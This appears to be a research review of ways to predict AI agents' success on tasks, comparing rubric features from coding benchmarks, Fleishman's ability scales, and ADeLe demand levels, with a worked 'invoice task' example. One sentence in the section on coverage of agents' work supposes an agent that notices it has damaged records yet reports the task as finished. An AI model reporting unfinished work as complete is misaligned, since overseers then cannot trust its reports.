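| Tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| All of SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| All of GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the features closed a little over half of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. Everywhere else they closed 30% to 40%. That is a real improvement, but it leaves most of the differences between tasks unexplained.

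For comparison, the team also had a language model turn each task and its solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a text without naming any features. On held-out tasks, embeddings did slightly better than the rubric in SWE-bench Pro and worse in the other three benchmarks. On entirely new benchmarks, the rubric did better by 0.02 to 0.03. An evaluator therefore loses little or no accuracy by using features that a person can read and argue about.

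Much of the useful information was outside the problem statement. In a separate test, the team took the best 15 of a larger pool of 28 features, at first from the problem statement alone and then with each further source added:

| Benchmark | Problem statement alone | + repository | + tests | + solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.786 | 0.797 | 0.833 | 0.845 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.718 | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.750 |
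| GSO | 0.710 | 0.713 | 0.728 | 0.774 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.789 | 0.796 | 0.797 | 0.799 |

The tests helped most on SWE-bench Verified, and the solution helped most on GSO. On Terminal-Bench, the problem statement alone was almost enough. These gains depend partly on the order in which the sources were added, because the sources overlap. On SWE-bench Pro, removing only the repository features from the full set lowered the AUC from 0.750 to 0.732, a larger drop than from removing either the tests or the solution. In practice, an evaluator can use a solution to predict a task's difficulty only after somebody has solved the task.

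The headline figures are probably a little high, because the researchers hand-picked the 15 features for being useful across all four benchmarks, then ran the final test on a different split of the same tasks. Even the "new" benchmarks had influenced the choice of features. The result can also depend on which model rates the tasks. With the rubric and embeddings combined, changing the model that scored the 12 features hardly mattered on SWE-bench Verified, where the AUC stayed between 0.835 and 0.842. On GSO, the AUC was 0.804 with Claude Opus 4.6 but 0.701 with GPT-5.4, slightly below the baseline. This comparison shows how well each model's scores predict, not how closely the models agree on individual tasks.

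### Why both results can be right

Ge and colleagues predicted success, while the GPT-5.4 study predicted the residuals, the part of success that human completion time did not explain. On a benchmark with tasks from five minutes to five hours, a rubric that captured only how long a task takes would predict success well, because agents fail more often on longer tasks, but it would be useless for predicting the residuals.

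Many of the 15 features are probably, in part, proxies for human time. A bug that needs deep investigation, or a fix that affects many parts of a large system, takes a person longer. Ge and colleagues also cite evidence that difficulty scores estimated from agents' results rise with the logarithm of human time. But they compared their features only with agents' average success rates, not with human time, so their results don't show how much the features add to human time as a predictor of success (their incremental validity). Testing this would take little work, because SWE-bench Verified includes contractors' rough estimates of how long each fix should take.

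Other differences between the studies could also contribute to the contrast. Ge and colleagues used graded scales, showed the rater the solution, combined all the features and had results from dozens of agents. The GPT-5.4 study used mostly yes-or-no factors, didn't show the rater solutions and had results from four models. Its tasks were also more varied, and a scale like codebase scope is more informative when every task is a repair to an existing program. Somebody would have to run the same rubric through both tests to find out how much of the contrast comes from human time and how much from better measurement.

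Even if the 15 features turned out to be mainly a substitute for human time, they would still be useful, because a language model can score a rubric for a tiny fraction of what human attempts cost. David Rein, a METR researcher, said in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that human attempts at METR's main set of tasks had cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and possibly low hundreds of thousands.

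### What the lists describe

Most items in all three rubrics are task characteristics, the basis that Wheaton and Hackman preferred. Ten of METR's 16 factors are task characteristics, including limited resources, a changing environment and the lack of a way to check answers. About half of Ge and colleagues' features also qualify, such as the size of the codebase and how specific the error report is, and many of the GPT-5.4 factors do too, such as internet access and a scoring tool.

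Behaviour requirements come next. If a task has the METR factors for seeking information or coordinating in real time, any successful agent must do those things. Debugging complexity and verification difficulty also rate functions that someone must perform. Ability requirements are rare. The clearest cases are domain knowledge and logical reasoning in Ge and colleagues' list, which resemble scales in ADeLe, a general rubric for what tasks demand of AI systems. The creativity score in the GPT-5.4 rubric is another.

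A few items are really behaviour descriptions. METR's factor for irreversible mistakes depends on what a weak human performer would do, and solution complexity is a rating of the change an expert made. Under the GPT-5.4 rubric, a task is divisible if a team of experts could finish it in less than a tenth of the time one expert would need.

Some items fit none of the four bases because they contain a forecast about AI. One item in the GPT-5.4 rubric is an explicit rating, from −10 to 10, of how much harder each task is for AI systems than for people. The rubric's factor for closeness to training data contains an implicit forecast. Few people outside an AI company know what its models trained on, so the rater has to guess from the sort of task that models usually handle well. The answer also changes with each new model, although the task stays the same. Even the factor for known approaches,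 the only one that passed the corrected test, depends on whether the approaches are available to the agent from its training or from material it can consult. Ge and colleagues' scores for atypicality and similar issues are milder cases, since common bugs are also common in training data.

Such items may even be the best predictors on the list. But an evaluator who learns that agents fail on tasks "far from their training data" still knows little about how to make the invoice task easier or harder, and cannot expect the score to hold for next year's models.

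An item that looks like a plain task characteristic can also contain a forecast. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) suggests that whether a task looks impossible to verify may depend as much on what models can currently do as on the task. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* (2026) objects that "hard to verify" covers too many things to be one category. For example, a task may be hard to check because each check is expensive or because people disagree about what a good result is. The GPT-5.4 rubric split verification into five factors in an attempt to avoid this problem, while Ge and colleagues kept a single scale from 1 to 5.

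### The case for home-made lists

The best argument for writing a new list is that evaluators can use what they already know about their own tasks. No general account of human abilities would include how precise an error message is or whether the tests cover edge cases, and a borrowed scale that missed such features would be at a disadvantage on coding benchmarks.

Evaluators can also quickly add features to their own lists or drop them. Greenblatt's idea about easily verified tasks, for example, appeared in a blog post and became a scored factor within the same year. Quick revision matters because agents' weaknesses change, so a feature that matters for one model may be irrelevant to the next. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so in two. Giving up too early accounted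 for eight of GPT-4's failures and 16 of o1's, although o1's failures were on harder tasks.

Rein is less hopeful about fine-grained descriptions of tasks. METR had tried to estimate the number of actions a task requires. He finds this an intuitive measure of difficulty, but it was hard to define and gave few good insights. He suspects that neural networks may be too inconsistent for anyone to specify clearly which features make them fail. His best guess was that evaluators would keep using the time horizon and adjust it with weightings for other factors. A short list written by the evaluators themselves would be enough for that if it predicts the residuals.

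Because evaluators are free to choose their own features, results based on one list can't easily be combined with results based on another. All three rubrics cover the permanent correction in the invoice task, but in different ways. METR's raters would consider whether the agent can reset its environment and whether a weak performer would do lasting damage in the first two hours. GPT-5.4 would mark the task as one where mistakes can be costly, and Claude Opus 4.6 would give it some score for side-effect risk. If agents turned out to fail more often on tasks with a high side-effect risk, an evaluator with METR's scores couldn't tell which of their own tasks that applied to.

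## Fleishman's ability requirement scales

Evaluators could combine their results if they all used the same list of task features. Fleishman and his colleagues tried to create such a list for human work. Their ability requirement scales rate how much of each of several dozen abilities a task needs, from deductive reasoning to finger dexterity. The scales came out of the AIR project, and the US government still uses a later version to describe occupations. The evidence for them is thinner than this long use suggests, especially for mostly mental tasks.

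### Finding abilities in test scores

Many of the abilities come from factor analysis, which looks for groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. Theologus, Romashko and Fleishman (1970), in another AIR project report, explain that after researchers find such a group, they vary the tests to find the limits of the ability behind it.

The analysis gives each test a loading on each ability. If the abilities are uncorrelated, the loading is the correlation between scores on the test and the inferred ability. The amount that one ability adds to the correlation between two tests is then

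contribution = loading of the first test × loading of the second test

In a 1954 study that Theologus and Fleishman (1971) later reused, Fleishman analysed 38 tests of movement and coordination taken by 400 people. A test of placing pegs with both hands had a loading of 0.61 on finger dexterity, and a test of assembling small parts had one of 0.55, so finger dexterity added 0.61 × 0.55, or about 0.34, to the correlation between them. A test of following a moving target had a loading of only 0.04, so finger dexterity added almost nothing to its correlation with either of the other tests.

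This kind of analysis can show that an everyday term is too broad. People who do well on one sort of strength task often don't do well on another, so Fleishman split "strength" into static, explosive and dynamic strength.

However, the method only detects abilities on which people differ. Everyone who takes a pegboard test needs to see the pegs, but if they all see well enough, eyesight won't explain who does best and its loading will be near zero. An agent can't do the invoice task without reading English, but that ability wouldn't show up in a study of current agents because they all have it.

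### From 50 abilities to 37

Theologus, Romashko and Fleishman based their list of abilities only partly on factor analysis. They started with the published factor analyses and, for thinking and perception, kept 19 abilities that researchers had identified in at least ten studies each. They took the movement abilities from Fleishman's own work. Colleagues found gaps in the list, so the three researchers added physical and sensory abilities, and a few that had little research behind them but seemed widely useful, such as attention and time sharing.

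The team also tried a short list of 12 broad abilities. Eighteen AIR staff rated tasks with either the short list or a detailed list of 49. The detailed list described the tasks more fully without reducing agreement among raters, so the team dropped the short one. They then expanded the memory abilities, which brought the detailed list to 50.

In the first pilot study, 25 AIR staff and 32 outside experts in psychological measurement rated up to six tasks on all 50 abilities. Rating all six took about five hours. Raters marked each ability as not involved, needed at the level of an average person, or needed above that level. They didn't know whether the average person was a beginner or had practised the task, which was a problem because Fleishman's earlier research had shown that the abilities a task requires change with practice.

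Control precision was the only ability for which a single rater's scores were reliable enough to use. The outside experts did no better than the staff. In one group, all 16 experts rated originality zero on all three of their tasks, which made their agreement on it look perfect.

For the second pilot, the team cut the list to 37 abilities. They merged abilities that raters had confused and removed the sensory ones, which needed more work than they had time for. They found no definitive study of memory to follow, and the staff couldn't agree on how to divide it, so they replaced five memory abilities with a single scale for memorising new information during a task. The scale excludes recall of anything learned long before.

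### How a scale works

In the 37-ability version, each ability has two facing pages in the rater's manual. The left page defines the ability and has a chart contrasting it with similar ones. For example, ideational fluency concerns the number of ideas a person produces, and the chart contrasts it with originality, which concerns their quality. The instructions tell raters to go by the definition and ignore the name, because they may know the name with a different meaning.

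The right page has a line from 1 to 7, with descriptions of high and low levels on one side and three example tasks on the other. Staff and students wrote about 1,000 candidate examples, and 18 graduate students rated each one on the scale it was meant to illustrate. For each scale, the team picked the high, middle and low examples whose ratings varied least, and placed each on the line at its average rating.

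A rater first decides whether the task needs the ability, and scores it 0 if it doesn't. Otherwise the rater asks whether the task needs more or less of the ability than each example, and marks a point on the line. The score should be the smallest amount of the ability that someone who has already learned the task needs to perform it without error.

This rule removed the ambiguity about the average person, but it causes a problem for agent tasks. Much of the work in the invoice task is finding the fault. Someone who had already learned this particular task would know where the fault is and need very little reasoning to type the correction. An evaluator would have to change the rule, perhaps by assuming that the agent has learned to repair software in general but has never seen this repository.

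### How well raters agreed

In the second pilot, 41 graduate students rated six tasks: driving a car, controlling air traffic, working sheet metal, operating a spacecraft, flying a helicopter and playing basketball. Nineteen used scales with the example tasks, and 22 used scales with only the descriptions of high and low levels. The examples made no difference to the reliability of the ratings.

About half of the scales had a reliability above 0.70 for the mean of five raters, compared with 28% to 42% in the first pilot. The team credited clearer definitions, better scales and fuller instructions. But the raters, two of the tasks and the list of abilities had also changed, so the comparison can't show which change helped.

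In about half of the cases where reliability was high, it was because raters agreed that the task didn't need the ability. This is useful, but raters who all know that driving requires no verbal expression may still disagree about how much reasoning it requires. For example, the 19 raters of the air traffic task used every score from 0 to 7 for inductive reasoning. About a fifth thought the task needed none, and about a tenth gave it the maximum.

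Familiarity with the task didn't clearly help either. The students knew far more about driving than about air traffic control, but their ratings of air traffic control agreed better.

### The 1971 validation

Theologus and Fleishman next asked whether the ratings were correct. They gave nine male students written descriptions of the 38 tests from the 1954 study and had them rate each test on the 37 scales. Eight of the scales matched abilities that the factor analysis had found, so the researchers could compare the students' ratings on those scales with the tests' factor loadings.

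Agreement among raters varied widely on these eight scales. The figures are reliabilities for the mean of all nine raters:

| Scale | Reliability, nine raters |
|---|---|
| Finger dexterity | 0.78 |
| Arm-hand steadiness | 0.78 |
| Manual dexterity | 0.76 |
| Control precision | 0.75 |
| Wrist-finger speed | 0.64 |
| Choice reaction time | 0.01 |
| Reaction time | 0.00 |
| Speed of limb movement | 0.00 |

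By the Spearman-Brown formula, even the best of these would have a reliability of only about 0.28 with one rater.

The students were fairly good at spotting the tasks that depended most on an ability. The two tests with high loadings on reaction time got the two highest ratings for it. All seven tests that loaded above 0.30 on finger dexterity were among the nine that the students rated highest for it. But the students also saw demands that the loadings didn't show. Seventeen other tests had average ratings of 2 or more for reaction time, although none had a loading above 0.25. Two tests of judging body posture tied for the second-highest rating on control precision, although their loadings on it were only 0.08 and 0.05.

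Theologus and Fleishman call these false positives and treat them as the raters' main error. Some may not be errors, because a loading shows whether an ability separates good performers from poor ones, while the raters judged how much of the ability the task needed. If a test requires quick reactions and everybody's reactions are quick enough, the rating should be above zero and the loading close to zero. An evaluator who wants to know which agents will pass a task needs something closer to the loading than to the ratings these scales produce.

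The second part of the study tested prediction. For 27 of the tests, the researchers could express average performance as the number of units completed per second, such as 3.98 taps per second on a tapping test. They chose six scales as candidate predictors, and three of them contributed significantly:

units per second = 5.03 − 2.37 × (gross body coordination) − 0.96 × (manual dexterity) − 0.74 × (arm-hand steadiness)

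People completed fewer units per second on tests with higher ratings. The multiple correlation was 0.69, or 0.64 after a correction for the small sample, so the three ratings accounted for about 41% of the variation in average performance. The correction allowed for three predictors, but the researchers had tried six, and allowing for all six would lower the correlation to roughly 0.56.

Another problem is that the tests used different units. A unit was a tap on one test and a pin placed in a hole on another, and placing a pin takes longer than tapping however skilled the person is. The equation therefore partly predicts how much work the test designer counted as one unit. The researchers also did not try the equation on new tasks, although they recommended doing so.

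All 38 tests in the 1971 validation were psychomotor, meaning that they measured movement and coordination. The validation therefore provides no evidence that ratings of cognitive abilities, such as deductive reasoning and memorisation, predict performance. Cognitive ratings are the ones that matter for most agents.

### The vigilance study

The scales also gave researchers in the AIR project a way to sort old experiments by the ability each task needed. If tasks that need the same ability respond in the same way to noise, feedback or fatigue, this sorting could reveal patterns that a mixed collection would hide. An evaluator might similarly hope that a scaffold's memory tool would help on all tasks with a high memorisation score.

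Levine, Romashko and Fleishman (1971) tried this with experiments on vigilance, in which people watch or listen for rare signals over a long period and usually detect fewer as time passes. They selected 53 studies with suitable data from 195 articles and sorted them by the ability that each task needed most. That ability was perceptual speed (the speed of comparing patterns) in 25 data sets, flexibility of closure (finding a known pattern in a more complex background) in another 25, selective attention in six and time sharing in two.

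In both large groups, people detected about 80% of signals at the start and about 65% after an hour. Performance then stayed at that level on the perceptual speed tasks but recovered almost to its starting level on the flexibility of closure tasks. The researchers concluded that sorting by ability had revealed a previously unseen difference.

This evidence is weak because the curves were drawn through the median scores by eye, and the difference between them wasn't tested for statistical significance. The two groups also look nearly identical in the individual studies. Detection tended to fall in 85% of the perceptual speed studies and 83% of the others, and the fall was statistically significant in half of the studies in each group.

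The recovery also disappeared when the researchers kept only tasks where one ability clearly dominated. Performance on the remaining flexibility of closure tasks fell throughout the 90 minutes, and fell faster towards the end. If the ability caused the recovery, these tasks should have shown it most clearly. A single rater's scores on these two scales also had reliabilities of just 0.27 and 0.21 in the 1970 pilot, so a different rater might have sorted many of the studies differently.

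### The scales in wider use

Later versions had 52 abilities, up from 37 in 1970. They added 12 sensory abilities (such as night vision and locating sounds), a scale for trunk strength, and two scales that came from splitting verbal comprehension and verbal expression into spoken and written forms.

The scales did well by Miller's standard of counting users. *Methodology for Identifying Abilities for Job Specialties (MIDAS)*, a report for the US Air Force, describes a review of 36 taxonomies that recommended the version Fleishman and the psychologist Michael Mumford published in 1988. In 1991 Fleishman and Mumford published a review of the scales' construct validity, meaning how far ratings on a scale reflect the ability it is named after. Their review wasn't an independent check, because they had developed the scales.

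Both men also helped design O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. *Development of Prototype Occupational Information Network Content Model* (Peterson, Mumford and colleagues, 1995) sets out the design. O*NET analysts rate each occupation on 52 abilities, scoring both the importance of each ability and the level required. The round of ratings published in December 2024 covered 101 occupations.

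The reported interrater reliabilities are very high. O*NET's *Cycle 25 Interrater Reliability Coefficients* lists 0.95 for both the importance and level ratings of facilities managers. In the previous round, chief executives had coefficients of 0.99 for both.

The 1970 figures show whether raters agree on which tasks need more of one ability, while the newer figures show whether they agree on which abilities one occupation needs more than others. The newer figures therefore don't mean that raters have solved the problems of 1970. Burgoyne and Reeder (2025), in the latest *Analyst Ratings of Occupational Abilities*, also report reliability across abilities within each occupation. Obvious contrasts between abilities raise this reliability, since almost anyone would say that a chief executive needs more spoken expression than explosive strength.

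The same effect would raise the reliability of ratings for the invoice task. Suppose raters agree that the task needs none of the 31 physical, psychomotor and sensory abilities on the list. On the other 21 abilities, the average score is 3, the variance between abilities is 2 and the variance between raters is also 2. One rater's reliability on those 21 is 2 / (2 + 2), or 0.50. Across all 52 it would be 0.79, and for a panel of eight raters it would be 0.97. The increase from 0.50 to 0.79 comes from the raters' agreement that software repair doesn't require stamina or the other 30 abilities, not from better judgement of how much reasoning the task needs.

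The raters are usually incumbents, who do the job, or analysts, who read a description of it. Incumbents know more about the job, but two people with the same job title may rate it differently because they do different work. Analysts all read the same description and can miss whatever it leaves out. *Interrater Agreement of Incumbent Job Specification Importance Ratings*, a dissertation, notes that little is known about the reliability or validity of such ratings, despite their importance in personnel work. O*NET published a comparison of incumbents' and analysts' ratings in 2006, but it covered skills, which the database lists separately from abilities.

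Raters of agent tasks have at least one fewer reason to disagree, because they can all examine exactly the same task. The closest equivalent to a job incumbent is an engineer who maintains the code, and METR's comparison of maintainers with contractors suggests that maintainers may be the more reliable raters.

### The invoice task on the cognitive scales

The table gives plausible scores for the invoice task on the 14 cognitive scales of the 1970 version. The scores are for an agent that has learned to repair software but hasn't seen this repository. The last two columns show each scale's reliability in the second pilot, for the raters who had example tasks.

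| Scale | Score, 0–7 | Reason | One rater | Five raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 3 | the complaint is short, but the agent must also read comments and documentation | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Verbal expression | 0 | nobody asked for a written report | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Ideational fluency | 2 | the agent needs several possible causes to check | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Originality | 1 | rounding errors have well-known remedies | 0.10 | 0.36 |
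| Memorisation | 3 | the agent must remember which causes it has excluded | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Problem sensitivity | 5 | it must notice that a careless script could damage correct records | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 3 | it must choose the right rounding rule | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Number facility | 1 | the computer does the arithmetic | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Deductive reasoning | 5 | it must work out which invoices a suspected fault would affect | 0.10 | 0.36 |
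| Inductive reasoning | 5 | it must find what the wrong invoices have in common | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Information ordering | 4 | it should repair and test the code before changing records | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Category flexibility | 2 | it may need to group the invoices in different ways | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Selective attention | 2 | most of the repository is irrelevant | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Time sharing | 0 | it never has to follow two sources at once | 0.42 | 0.78 |

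This profile contains information that the time a human takes doesn't. A four-hour job writing a user manual would score much higher on verbal expression and lower on deductive reasoning. If an agent reasons well but writes badly, the profiles can help us choose which of the two jobs to give it.

The three highest scores are on scales that one rater can't use reliably. The two most reliable scales concern mathematics and arithmetic, which matter less here. Ratings of deductive reasoning would need about 36 raters to reach a reliability of 0.80. These figures come from only six tasks, three of which involved driving or flying, and reliability depends on how much the tasks differ, so the figures could be different for a set of programming tasks. Still, they give no reason to trust a single colleague's score.

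The profile also omits much of what makes the task risky for an agent. If the evaluator added a command that restores the original records, mistakes would be easy to undo, and an agent that checks its work would be more likely to finish correctly. Yet the scores would barely change, because the task would still require the same reasoning. One rater might lower the problem sensitivity score by a point, thinking that foresight matters less when mistakes are reversible, but another might keep it the same.

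The ratings do not show whether the tests are hidden from the agent. Raters have to imagine a performance without errors, so they give the same score whether the agent can run the tests, knows only that they exist, or faces tests so lenient that a partial repair would pass. Access to the tests can decide whether an agent succeeds, since one that sees a failing test for the stored records will probably go back and correct those records.

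The scores depend on the agent's tools but don't show which tools it has. Number facility gets a 1 because the agent can have the computer recalculate the invoices. Without the terminal, the rating might be a 4. The rater has to decide what the tools will do before rating what is left for the agent. No scale covers whether the agent must know how to query a database or recover from a failed command.

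### Coverage of agents' work

IO Solutions' *Fleishmans Taxonomy of Human Abilities* (2017) describes the taxonomy's aim as a basic set of abilities that could characterise the demands of most performance situations. The list of 52 abilities comes reasonably close for human work. It can describe the jobs of a surgeon, a removal worker and an accountant in the same terms, which no agent rubric can yet do.

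For agents, most of the list is idle:

| Group | Abilities | Use for an agent that works through a terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 21 | most apply, but spatial orientation and a few others rarely do |
| Psychomotor | 10 | none |
| Physical | 9 | none |
| Sensory | 12 | none |

Thirty-one of the 52 abilities, or 60%, are therefore physical, psychomotor or sensory. A few sensory scales could apply to other agents, such as near vision for one that reads screenshots or speech recognition for one that answers the telephone. Robots would need more of the list. But for software agents, the scales distinguish between tasks mainly by the 21 cognitive abilities.

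Several things that agents need have no scale, including knowledge and persistence over a long task. An agent that has never come across a particular accounting library may fail the invoice task however well it reasons, but O*NET lists knowledge separately, and the 1970 memorisation scale explicitly excluded material learned earlier. Stamina refers to physical exertion, and no cognitive scale distinguishes ten minutes of deduction from four hours of it.

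The list also has no ability for checking one's own work or for recognising when to stop and ask. Problem sensitivity covers noticing that something is wrong, but not what the agent does next. An agent could notice that its script had changed too many records, describe the problem accurately, and still report the task as finished. Kwa and colleagues found that o1 often gave up too early, and a profile of the invoice task's ability requirements would not reveal this tendency.

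## Ability scales rewritten for AI systems

Most of Fleishman's scales are of no use for software agents, and none covers knowledge. Researchers have since built similar scales around abilities that matter for AI systems. One set, ADeLe, is better than a single difficulty rating at predicting whether a language model will answer a question correctly. But the tests used exam-style questions and models that are now old, so they don't show how well ADeLe would work for agents.

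### From yes-or-no marks to demand levels

ADeLe grew out of work by José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia who wanted a list of abilities that would apply to people, animals and machines. He drew on studies of human abilities (including Thurstone's), animal cognition research and the AI literature. In 2019 he and the philosopher Karina Vold proposed 14 general abilities. Songül Tolan and colleagues then wrote a rubric for marking each ability as needed or not needed, and in 2021 applied it to tasks from worker surveys, occupational databases and AI benchmarks. These marks can show that the invoice task needs quantitative reasoning, but not that it needs less of it than an Olympiad problem.

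In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026 with a long supplement of further tests), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no marks with levels. They kept seven of the 14 abilities, leaving out those that don't apply to text, such as auditory processing, and split three of the seven to make 11 scales. They added five scales for knowledge and three for things that make a question harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question, or one like it, is to have appeared in books or online. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. Unguessability is the chance that a guess would be wrong, so a question with four options scores 75 out of 100.

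The other 18 scales run from 0 (not needed) to 5+, with a description and three example questions for each level. Zhou and colleagues wanted a level to mean the same on every scale, so they wrote the rubrics using a rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(l − 1) can answer a question at level l. That is one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5, though these proportions aren't measurements. The table gives plausible levels for the invoice task.

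| Scale | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and scanning | 3 | the fault is a few lines in a whole repository |
| Verbal comprehension | 2 | the complaint is short and the documentation ordinary |
| Verbal expression | 1 | nobody asked for a report |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | 3 | the agent must find what the wrong invoices have in common |
| Identifying relevant information | 3 | most of the repository is irrelevant |
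| Critical thinking | 3 | it must monitor a repair with several stages |
| Calibrating knowns and unknowns | 3 | it must notice when it can't be sure that a record is wrong |
| Mind modelling and social cognition | 1 | it must work out what the person complaining wants |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | it must deduce which invoices a suspected fault would affect |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | it must choose a rounding rule |
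| Spatio-physical reasoning | 0 | nothing in the task is physical |
| Knowledge of formal sciences | 4 | these include computer science |
| Knowledge of applied sciences | 2 | some bookkeeping helps |
| Everyday knowledge | 1 | it must know what an invoice is |
| Knowledge of natural and of social sciences (two scales) | 0 | neither matters |
| Atypicality | 2 | rounding faults are common, but this repository is new to the agent |
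| Volume | 3 or 4 | an expert needs four hours |
| Unguessability | near 100 | there are no options to choose from |

This profile includes the programming knowledge that Fleishman's scales leave out, and its critical thinking and calibration scales partly cover checking one's own work. But like Fleishman's scales, it has no scale for whether the correction is permanent or whether the tests are hidden.

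### From rated questions to an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues collected questions from 20 benchmarks, divided into 63 types that they call tasks. These range from law school admission tests to predicting the products of chemical reactions. GPT-4o read each question together with one rubric at a time, reasoned step by step and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. The team removed questions that GPT-4o flagged as faulty, subjective or ambiguous. They also removed questions if two other grading runs, one by GPT-4o and one by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not clearly agree on the answers. That left 16,108 questions, which 15 models answered. OpenAI's Babbage-002 got 10% right and its o1 got 84%.

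To find a model's ability on one scale, the team first selects the questions on which no other scale has a higher level. It works out the model's success rate at each level and fits a falling curve of the form

P(success at level l) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(l − a)))

Here s is how steeply success falls as the level rises, and a is the model's ability, the level at which it succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge, based on 3,785 questions. A model's abilities on all 18 scales make up its ability profile.

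The formula closely resembles the item response model, but the difficulty comes from a rubric instead of other models' results. A question therefore has a difficulty before any model attempts it, and adding new models to the study doesn't change the abilities of old ones. The mix of questions also matters less. Llama got 62% of those 3,785 questions right. If the team had included many more copies of the level 5 questions, that percentage would have fallen below 40%, but Llama's success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would have stayed the same.

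The method separates the abilities only roughly. A question at level 4 for logical reasoning may also be at level 4 on three other scales, and a failure on it lowers the estimates for all four abilities. Estimates of high ability are also partly guesswork. The strongest models still answered many level 5 questions correctly, so the data doesn't show where their success would drop to half. Zhou and colleagues complete the curve by assuming that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20. Estimates for more recent models would depend even more on this assumption.

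### How closely people and GPT-4o agreed

Five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 50 questions for each scale, with three people rating each question. They then met to discuss the large disagreements and settled on one level per question. The agreement index averaged 0.83 among the raters before the meeting, and 0.86 between their agreed levels and GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's lowest agreement with the raters was 0.75, on the scale for knowledge of applied sciences.

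These figures look far better than those for Fleishman's scales, but they measure something else. The index, known as r_WG, compares the raters' disagreement with the disagreement that would result from random ratings:

r_WG = 1 − (variance between raters on a question) / (variance of random ratings)

With six equally likely levels, random ratings have a variance of about 2.92. If every rater tossed a coin for each question and answered 2 or 3, the variance between raters would be 0.25 and r_WG would be 0.91. But the intraclass correlation would be zero, because the ratings would contain no information about which questions are more demanding. The actual sample included questions at every level, so the raters had real differences to find, and GPT-4o's ratings would not predict success if they were coin tosses. Still, an r_WG of 0.86 does not show that ADeLe has solved the reliability problems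 the AIR team had with reasoning scales in 1970.

### Predicting success on new questions

For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest to estimate the model's chance of success from a question's 19 scores. A random forest averages the results of many decision trees, each a series of splits such as "is logical reasoning above 3?". The researchers compared this predictor with a random forest that used the average embedding of the question's words, and with a small Llama model trained to predict success from the question's text.

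In the simplest test, which used held-out questions of familiar types, the predictor using ADeLe's scores had an AUC of 0.882 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.852 for the embeddings and 0.879 for the trained Llama model. When the team held out whole types of question, ADeLe's AUC fell to 0.852, the embeddings' to 0.789 and the Llama model's to 0.831. When it held out whole benchmarks, ADeLe's AUC for GPT-4o was still 0.826. For o1, ADeLe's AUC fell further, from 0.853 on familiar types to 0.811 on new types and 0.710 on new benchmarks.

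The supplement allows a comparison with simpler predictors. The figures below are AUCs averaged over the 15 models, with stronger models weighted more heavily.

| Predictor | Familiar types | New types | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 scores | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| The six most useful scores | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
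| All except those three | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| One rating of overall difficulty, from 1 to 5 | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Trained Llama model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

On familiar types of question, the trained Llama model did as well as the 19 scores. The scores did better on unfamiliar questions, where the embeddings did worse than guessing. On new benchmarks, the percentages predicted from the scores differed from the actual success rates by about four percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the Llama model.

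But much of ADeLe's advantage over a single difficulty rating disappears on new benchmarks. The rating came from asking GPT-4o how difficult each question was. ADeLe's 19 scores had an AUC 0.11 higher than the rating's on familiar types, but only 0.05 higher on new benchmarks. The result on new benchmarks matters most to an evaluator with an unfamiliar task, and it suggests that a large part of what transfers is general difficulty.

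The results also bear on whether ability scales improve predictions that already use human time. Volume is a logarithmic estimate of human time, so the row with only atypicality, volume and unguessability already includes human time. Adding the other 16 scores raised the AUC by about 0.10 in all three tests. This is evidence of incremental validity, which Ge and colleagues' study of coding tasks did not provide. However, GPT-4o estimated the times, and only in whole levels, so the other scores might have added less if human times had been measured.

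Zhou and colleagues' AUCs aren't comparable with those of Ge and colleagues, who pooled the results of many agents. Zhou and colleagues built a separate predictor for each model, so predicting that model's average success rate for every question would give an AUC of exactly 0.5. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a general audience, reports "~88% accuracy" on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This figure appears to be the AUC of 0.88 on familiar types of question, and an AUC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions were right.

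None of the questions was an agent task. The models answered in text, with no tools and no results of earlier actions to respond to. Zhou and colleagues excluded questions that needed long answers or had several valid ones, so the selection favoured work that is easy to grade. They acknowledge having little evidence on tasks that involve interaction or adaptive decisions. The models were from early 2025 or before. Current models would probably answer most of these questions correctly, which would leave few failures for the scales to explain.

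### Language models as raters and subjects

GPT-4o both rated the questions and answered them. It might have given high levels to questions that were hard for it, in which case the levels would predict its own failures rather than describe the questions. Other models might fail on the same questions, so the levels could also predict their results without showing what made the questions hard.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, use the same method and give a partial reply. They argue that the rating model only applies a rubric containing the judgment of human experts, and that models have been shown to agree well with experts in this role. The subject's abilities are separate from the rater's classifications.

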